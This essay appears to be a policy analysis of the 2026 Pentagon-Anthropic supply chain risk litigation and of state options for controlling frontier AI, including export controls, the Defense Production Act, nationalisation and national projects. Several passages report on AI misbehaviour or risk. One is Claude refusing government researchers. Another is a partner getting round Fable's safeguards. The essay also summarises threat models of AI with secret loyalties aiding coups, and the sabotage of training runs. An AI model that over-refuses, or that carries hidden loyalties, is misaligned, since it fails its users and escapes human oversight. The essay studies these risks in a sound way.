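Anthropic took a middle position, selling to the armed forces but keeping some limits. The fullest public account of how this arrangement broke down is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had spent 18 months obtaining a Top Secret clearance. It gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave the public, allowing foreign intelligence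 analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see what military users typed, or change or switch off a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

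A military operation made the talks harder. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology on 3 January, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and told the Pentagon it did not object to the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating with the company, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the details from the appeal court's opinion.

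On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred any company that did business with the military from doing any with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement on classified networks the same day.

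On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it lets the government exclude that supplier from contracts. The government had normally used the label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

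### The courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI in wartime. The United States was then at war with Iran.

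On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had misused the law. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. By then the government had conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The decision covers only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Trump's order to other agencies and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors remain blocked.

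Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to one because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

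### Why two statutes gave two results

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the defence title of the U.S. Code dates from a defence act for 2011, and section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | sabotage, introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
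| Which court ruled | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September |

Lin interpreted the first law as targeting covert acts, such as a foreign supplier hiding malicious code in a router. Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms, and she found no reason to believe it would secretly damage its own model. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute her reading. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court treated her case as different because the 2018 law covers "any person", whether hostile or not.

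The remaining question was what "manipulate" meant. Katsas took it to mean arrange, operate or control. On this reading, a developer manipulates a model whenever it trains the model to behave a certain way, and the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Henderson objected that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it should also mean something deceptive. On the majority's reading, the law could apply to any AI developer, since all of them train their models.

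The courts also described the technology in different but compatible ways. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon tests every new one before use. The D.C. Circuit stressed that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic decides how to train them. Whether Anthropic's control over training is a serious risk depends on how much the Pentagon's tests can reveal. Government lawyers argued that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them the way it checks hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. If they are right, the Pentagon has the same problem with every supplier's models.

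The courts' disagreement about free speech was over why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, not over the wording of the statutes. Both accepted that Anthropic's statements about AI safety were protected, and asked whether those statements caused the exclusion. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years, and that nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit concluded instead that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term.

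The record supports both explanations. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February concerned the contract term, and he set the deadline before Amodei published his refusal. But a dispute over a contract term hardly explains why Hegseth would try to stop a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. The D.C. Circuit considered only the narrower exclusion, which makes its conclusion easier to defend.

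### The case for the military

An army needs tools that work when it needs them. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court had some evidence for this worry. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that it relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the public version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

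Uncertainty about the terms may be a bigger problem than a sudden refusal. If software built on Claude proposed targets and an officer had ten seconds to approve each one, lawyers could argue for weeks about whether it was an autonomous weapon. Michael says Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company to ask for an exception, but the officer would have no time to call. A military that accepts such a restriction has to settle what it covers in advance or avoid using the tool in borderline cases.

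Another question is who should decide, since the President and Congress, who make the rules on the use of force, are elected and Amodei is not. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

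This argument is strongest if the state has no other supplier. If one company declines to sell its product for a particular purpose, the state can still pursue that purpose with another supplier. If every company capable of building the technology refused the same use, they would together have a veto over public policy. In February 2026 the Pentagon had at least three other suppliers, as Hegseth told Amodei.

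Michael's other argument concerns contractors. In an interview on 20 November, he said that Anthropic's terms exclude weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If a prime contractor builds a missile's software around Claude, the Pentagon inherits limits it never negotiated. This is a good reason to control what goes into weapons, but a weaker reason for a security designation, because Lin found that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to provide ways to deal with subcontractors. Michael also described much wider restrictions than the two the courts recorded.

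### The case for the company

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. If a system chose 10,000 targets and got one in 200 wrong, it would attack 50 wrong targets. The developer has usually tested the model more than anyone else, so its warning deserves attention. But the Pentagon runs its own tests, knows more about war, and might accept an error rate lower than its soldiers'.

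Anthropic argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, a government agency can lawfully buy some location records from data brokers. A few analysts could use these records to follow a few hundred people, while an AI model could piece together the movements of millions. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would permit this until Congress or the courts restricted it, and officials would usually make the first judgement of what is lawful. The counterargument is that companies should ask Congress to change the law rather than write their own version into contracts, though Anthropic was doing both.

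The retaliation claim matters beyond Anthropic because trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. She wrote that an IT supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms. Lin also pointed to inconsistencies in the government's conduct. Within the same hour, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. The government also kept talking to the company after calling it an unacceptable risk, and sought access to its newest model.

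### What each side could threaten

The Pentagon could sign up other AI companies faster than it could stop using Anthropic's Claude. Hegseth had three other companies ready to sign, and OpenAI did so within hours of Trump's order. Yet the order gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude, and US Central Command reportedly used Claude in the bombing of Iran after the ban, including to identify targets. Its staff had built Claude into their work, as had contractors, some of whom had to re-engineer products they were already selling to the government.

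The cost of migration depends on how widely the ban applies, which remains unclear. Government lawyers told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That concession concerned the law that Lin later ruled on. Steptoe reports that the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly under the 2018 law, though it had told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products. Mondaq gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all its work with Anthropic.

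Anthropic's other customers protected it. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with fears and doubts. Its revenue for the first half of the year was still $16.3 billion. But Lin had blocked the widest measures within a month, so this figure does not show that the threat was empty. If every Pentagon supplier had been forced to choose between the Pentagon and Claude, many would have dropped Claude, because an AI model was easier to replace than their largest customer.

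The government wanted Anthropic's next model, which also gave the company some leverage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and offered it for cyber defence. Amodei met senior White House officials that month, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos. In May Michael described the model as "a separate national security moment". He could therefore call Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain while other agencies worked with the company.

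The Pentagon accepted OpenAI as a replacement for Anthropic, even though OpenAI says its signed agreement has limits at least as broad as Anthropic's. OpenAI says the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon may have accepted these limits because of their wording, which might only restate what the law already requires or leave the Pentagon to interpret them. The public cannot tell, because the documents are heavily redacted. If the limits do bind the Pentagon, its acceptance of them undercuts its argument that such limits are an unacceptable risk in themselves.

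Employees had less influence than in 2018. Workers at OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies signed agreements for classified work anyway. Rivals also had a commercial reason to sign, since Anthropic's exclusion left its military business open to them. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would later have to accept the Defense Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

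## Ways a state could take control of frontier AI

The Pentagon lost a supplier when it excluded Anthropic, but this gave it no say over how the company trains or sells its models. The US government has other legal tools for getting such a say, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Lever | Legal basis | Precedent | What the state would control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required testing or approval | Export control law, or a new statute | Licences for drugs, aircraft and reactors | Whether and when a company releases a model |
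| Priority orders | Defense Production Act, Title I | Pandemic supplies | Which orders a company fills first, and perhaps on what terms |
| Loans and share stakes | Title III of the same Act, or money voted for an industry | Intel, 2025 | Whatever the attached voting rights cover |
| Public computing | Budgets of existing agencies | Supercomputers at the national laboratories | Its own machines and the research done on them |
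| A single state-led project | Contracts and appropriations, probably a new statute | Manhattan Project, Intelsat | Research, finished models and access to both |
| Nationalisation | An Act of Congress, with compensation | Telephones in 1918, atomic materials in 1946 | Everything the company owns |

### Testing and approval

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had set the limit at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order creates no licensing requirement, so a developer may decline. However, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework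 For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that the risk of official scrutiny could make participation close to mandatory in practice.

Ten days later the government used a much stronger power, export controls. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes a letter from the Commerce Secretary ordering Anthropic to get a licence before sharing two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with any foreign national. The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

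The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models because it was worried after a partner company found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw less serious than the government did. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered officials wider early access. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

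A law meant to keep technology from foreigners cut off Americans too, but only because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign. A company that checks citizenship would lose its foreign users if it received the same letter, but could keep serving Americans. Export controls also do not regulate how a company trains its next model.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some review before release is reasonable but objects to how the administration runs it. Officials have not published what triggers a review, when the 30 days begin or how a developer can appeal. She would let a company release its model when the 30 days end unless the government names a legal power to stop the release and gives its reasons in writing.

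A law would also need to define which models it covers. Several proposals set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training. De Mooy notes that developers can stay under the threshold, or add dangerous abilities after training with little extra computing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends the count as a proxy because governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. He proposes first requiring developers to give notice of a planned training run, then to write a safety case, as for a nuclear power station, and eventually to get approval. He would deny chips to companies that refused to comply.

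### Priority orders

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, the President can make a company fill orders needed for national defence before its other orders. If a chipmaker owes a cloud company 1,000 processors and the Army places a priority order for 200, the Army gets its 200 first. The state could apply this power without much legal difficulty to the chips, electrical equipment and computing time that AI needs.

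Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to use the Act on Anthropic was much more ambitious. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the legal problem. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, is quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) as saying that the government might demand the existing model without the contractual limits on its use, or might demand that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The law on the first demand is contested, and he calls the second more extreme. The existing model looks like a product the Army can demand ahead of other customers, but Anthropic has never made the retrained one.

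An expert quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) said no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. President Biden invoked it in 2023 to make AI companies share safety test results, but he relied on its weaker information-gathering powers, and Trump repealed that order. Hegseth did not carry out his threat. Congress must also periodically renew the Act, and the extension in force during the dispute ran only to September 2026. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) objects to the wider reliance on the Act, because presidents of both parties have used an ever broader idea of national defence to subsidise industries they favour.

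### Loans, shares and public computers

Title III of the Act provides loans, purchases and other incentives for critical production. Such funding can also buy ownership, though the size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it brings. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted grants promised to Intel, the chipmaker, into 9.9% of its shares, at a cost of $8.9 billion. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained a financial interest but little control. Two months earlier, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy US Steel, it had received a single "golden share" that lets it block the firm from closing plants or moving production abroad.

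Proposals for AI vary just as widely. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and officials have held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ownership would give the state a reason to regulate gently. If it held half of a company worth $1 trillion, and delaying an unsafe model cut the share price by 5%, the delay would cost the Treasury $25 billion on paper.

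The state can also build its own computers. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. This requires no new power over companies. But the mission relies on private firms for chips and models, and the Pentagon's plan for its own AI computing still lacks funding. Public computers would help officials test models and do research that companies neglect, but they would not give the state control over private frontier AI unless it spent on the scale that the companies do.

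### Joint projects and Intelsat

The Manhattan Project, in which private contractors built and ran government plants, is the usual model for a single state-led project. Satellite communications provide a milder model. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created Comsat, a private company in which telephone and telegraph firms could hold half the shares and the President appointed three of the fifteen directors. In 1964 eleven countries formed Intelsat, a consortium to own a worldwide satellite network. Members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat began with about 61% of the votes and managed the system, so the United States controlled the project without the government owning it. By 1969 Intelsat had satellites over three oceans.

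Belfield proposes a similar partnership for AI between companies, the United States and its allies, which would begin with a pilot and later take in other projects. Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, have also studied Intelsat as a model for governing AI. One weakness of the comparison is that a telephone network becomes more useful to its members with every country that joins, whereas members of an AI project might want to keep its best models from everyone else. Even Intelsat did not bring in the Soviet Union, which set up a rival network with its allies in 1971.

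### Nationalisation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the strongest American precedent for public ownership of a technology. Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and of nearly every plant that could make it. It also barred patents on atomic weapons and restricted information about them, including information discovered by private scientists. Owners of bomb material were entitled to compensation, but there were hardly any because the government had built the plants. Congress let private companies run reactors under licence from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964.

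The telephone industry is a closer match to frontier AI, because it was private and already served the public. In July 1918 Congress authorised President Wilson to take over the telephone and telegraph networks for the war. The Post Office controlled them for a year, paid the companies, left their managers largely in place and raised prices.

A president cannot do this alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had not authorised the seizure and had rejected a similar power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

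The ruling bears on a radical proposal by the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who wants the public to seize the AI companies without paying their owners. He argues that a few unaccountable men hold something like a weapon of mass destruction, which they expect to destroy office jobs, and that outsiders cannot see into their laboratories. He calls this a question of sovereignty. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) proposes using the Defense Production Act. The 1950 Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, and the Constitution requires just compensation when the state takes private property. Buying a company worth $1 trillion would cost almost seven times what Congress voted for the Pentagon's research in 2026. Ackerman also objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, but seizure would give their models to the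 government that runs it.

In the R Street Institute article, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as shares. He argues that competition between firms is how an industry finds out which ideas work, and that officials would replace it with political choices about which firms and applications deserve support. He prefers taxes and general regulation, and does not oppose every safety rule. His argument is strongest against a single state-owned developer and weaker against a minority stake like the one in Intel, which left several chipmakers competing.

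### Where the United States stands

Washington has so far chosen one of the weaker options in the table. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and report the results to a committee of independent directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The text also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes.

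Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and announced deadlines. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an auditor, and by 31 January its board committee should have met and minimum internal standards should be in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will write those standards themselves. Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had told the Senate that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and had asked for binding standards set by the government.

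On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, a former financial regulator, leads it, and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair. The force will not do AI research. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the cost of too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The force's charter also covers whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton's own priorities may matter as much as the charter. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, as quoted in Financial Express'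 *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
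| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Before release | Models must meet federal standards | The regulator must approve | No binding federal standards |
| Limits on pace | The regulator may cap the growth of capabilities or of computing | None described | None described |

The SAFE AI Act would give the state the most control, including over a company's internal development. Its regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research by requiring a certain level of human oversight. But most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which is as long as the whole race lasts in the scenario Gan models. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

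The administration opposes rules of this kind, and Trump could veto them. Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development slowed, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. If they all voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Only one Republican, Celeste Maloy, currently backs any of the three bills. Wiblin therefore suggests attaching popular measures to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence act. House Republicans and Democrats have cooperated before. In July, Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, who told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

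### The argument for one national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for going further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the government would be running an AI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could safely handle a system far more capable than people. The companies might work for the state as Lockheed does, without the state having to own them. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. It asked for multi-year contracts for AI and cloud companies and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act.

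The argument assumes that China is racing for the same goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found no obvious public effort of that kind, and the commission's critics complained that it offered little evidence of one. Supporters can answer that a secret project would leave little evidence, and that the scientists who urged Roosevelt to build the bomb could not prove that Germany was building one. But those scientists were mostly wrong about Germany. American investigators following the Allied armies found in late 1944 that the German project was nowhere near a weapon. A similar mistake about China would do more harm if China does not yet have a crash programme and an American one persuades it to start.

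Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on one project being faster than several companies. Merging them would pool their chips and end duplicated work, which matters more as training gets more expensive. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times the computing behind GPT-4, draw five gigawatts and require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. He concludes that only the richest companies and states could pay. But a state that is slow to provide money would be at a disadvantage, as a small company would. Investors have kept putting money into AI companies while the Pentagon waits for Congress to settle its budget. Belfield also warns that the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build, whereas Aschenbrenner's project would have to exist within about a year. Separate companies can also try different methods, which reduces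 the damage from any one bad idea, and a merged project would keep this advantage only if it ran rival teams.

Security is a stronger premise for a national project. The research institute RAND ranks protection for AI models from level 1 to level 5. Level 3 would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached it. Stopping a foreign state takes level 5 and probably help from intelligence agencies. A government project could impose guards, clearances and isolated networks, but Klaus Fuchs passed the atomic bomb's design to Moscow from inside an Army project. Holding everything at one site would also make that site a bigger target for spies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the effect of centralising on security unclear for reasons like these. Congress could require better security of several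 companies without merging them, so this premise supports a security law at least as well as a national project.

The last premise is that a lead gives developers time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thinks the difference between a lead of a year or two and one of a month or two could decide whether developers can solve safety problems before a rival catches up. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since a leader with a larger advantage can be more cautious. But a national project may not enlarge the lead. Suppose American companies are 12 months from a decisive system and China is 24 months away. A national project cuts the American time to 9 months. If China responds by cutting its own time by a third, to 16 months, the lead falls from 12 months to 7. Leaders must also be willing to use the lead for safety work, and the Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany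 surrendered.

Merging American companies into one project would end the contest between them, which causes most of the danger in Gan's model. That reason for a project is easier to defend than beating China, but a common speed limit like the one in the SAFE AI Act could achieve much the same.

### Sabotage and coups

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a different objection to the proposal for a Manhattan Project, which they think wrongly assumes that rivals would do nothing to stop it. A state that expected the winner to dominate it could corrupt the training run, hack the power supply or, in the last resort, bomb the data centre, which would be hard to hide because it would use as much electricity as a city. They expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back because it knows the others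 would sabotage any attempt to take control.

This kind of deterrence depends on rivals seeing the danger in time. A software breakthrough may not show up in satellite photographs, and an attack might start a war while delaying the project by only a few months. China could attack private data centres too, so merging them changes the risk of attack only if it makes American aims look more threatening. An openly announced race for superiority would do that, but a joint project that offered other countries a share of the benefits might not.

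Forethought worries most about the project's owners. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to help them, and that advanced AI could replace those helpers. They identify three dangers: AI systems loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access to AI abilities such as planning and hacking. A single project would worsen the third danger, because no rival laboratory would have comparable models to help it notice or resist abuse.

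Private companies pose the same danger, and a chief executive answers to fewer people than a president does. A state project would have courts, inspectors and congressional committees above it, at least on paper, although the Manhattan Project's secrecy left Congress with little oversight. The Forethought researchers want several institutions to oversee the most capable systems, and want developers to train those systems to follow rules against helping anyone seize power illegally.

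### How far AI resembles the bomb

Nearly every proposal in this debate borrows from 1945. The table compares the bomb in that year with frontier AI in 2026.

| | Atomic bomb | Frontier AI | Easier or harder to control than the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Advanced chips | Easier to find, harder to take back |
| Owner | The state | Private companies | Harder |
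| Civilian use | Almost none | Most of the revenue | Harder |
| Theft | A thief still needs factories | A thief has the finished model | Harder |
| Finish line | A test explosion | None agreed | Harder |
| Staff | Many thousands | A small number of researchers, with AI doing more of the work | Depends on how much AI can do |

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds best for chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making them have only one to three suppliers, whereas every item that the main nuclear export group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government could use that bottleneck to decide who trains the largest models. But the state made its own uranium and knew where it was, while companies have already spread chips across private data centres in many countries. Physics also fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, whereas better software keeps reducing the computing needed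 for a given ability.

Civilian use of frontier AI makes drastic state control harder. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project noticed when Groves closed a plant for repairs. But when Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, hospitals, universities and banks that had built on them faced losing them suddenly, according to De Mooy. Stricter controls would meet resistance from thousands of firms, many in the districts of the legislators who would have to approve those controls.

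Soviet physicists who had Fuchs's bomb design still had to find uranium and build plants. Someone who steals an AI model's weights doesn't have to do that work. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief needs computers to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train. Secrecy may therefore protect a lead in AI for less time than it protected the bomb, unless security improves greatly.

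The lack of a clear end point weakens the case for a crash programme in particular. Groves knew he had succeeded when the Trinity test worked on 16 July 1945. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose banning systems that match or exceed human thinking, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and the commission wants to be first to build roughly the same thing. Models already beat people at some tasks and fail at others, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether a project had crossed the ban's threshold or met the commission's goal. Without a clear end point, the project's emergency powers would also have no obvious expiry date.

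Finally, the atomic bomb project depended on scientists who could quit. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, once he learned that Germany had no bomb, but few followed him. AI researchers can refuse such work more easily, because rival employers want to hire them. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts, so the government could order a company to serve the Army before other customers but could not order its engineers to stay. The researchers' ability to quit becomes a weaker check on the state as AI does more of the research. Training models to refuse some requests could partly replace that check, but in its draft terms for OpenAI the Pentagon asked for as few refusals as possible.
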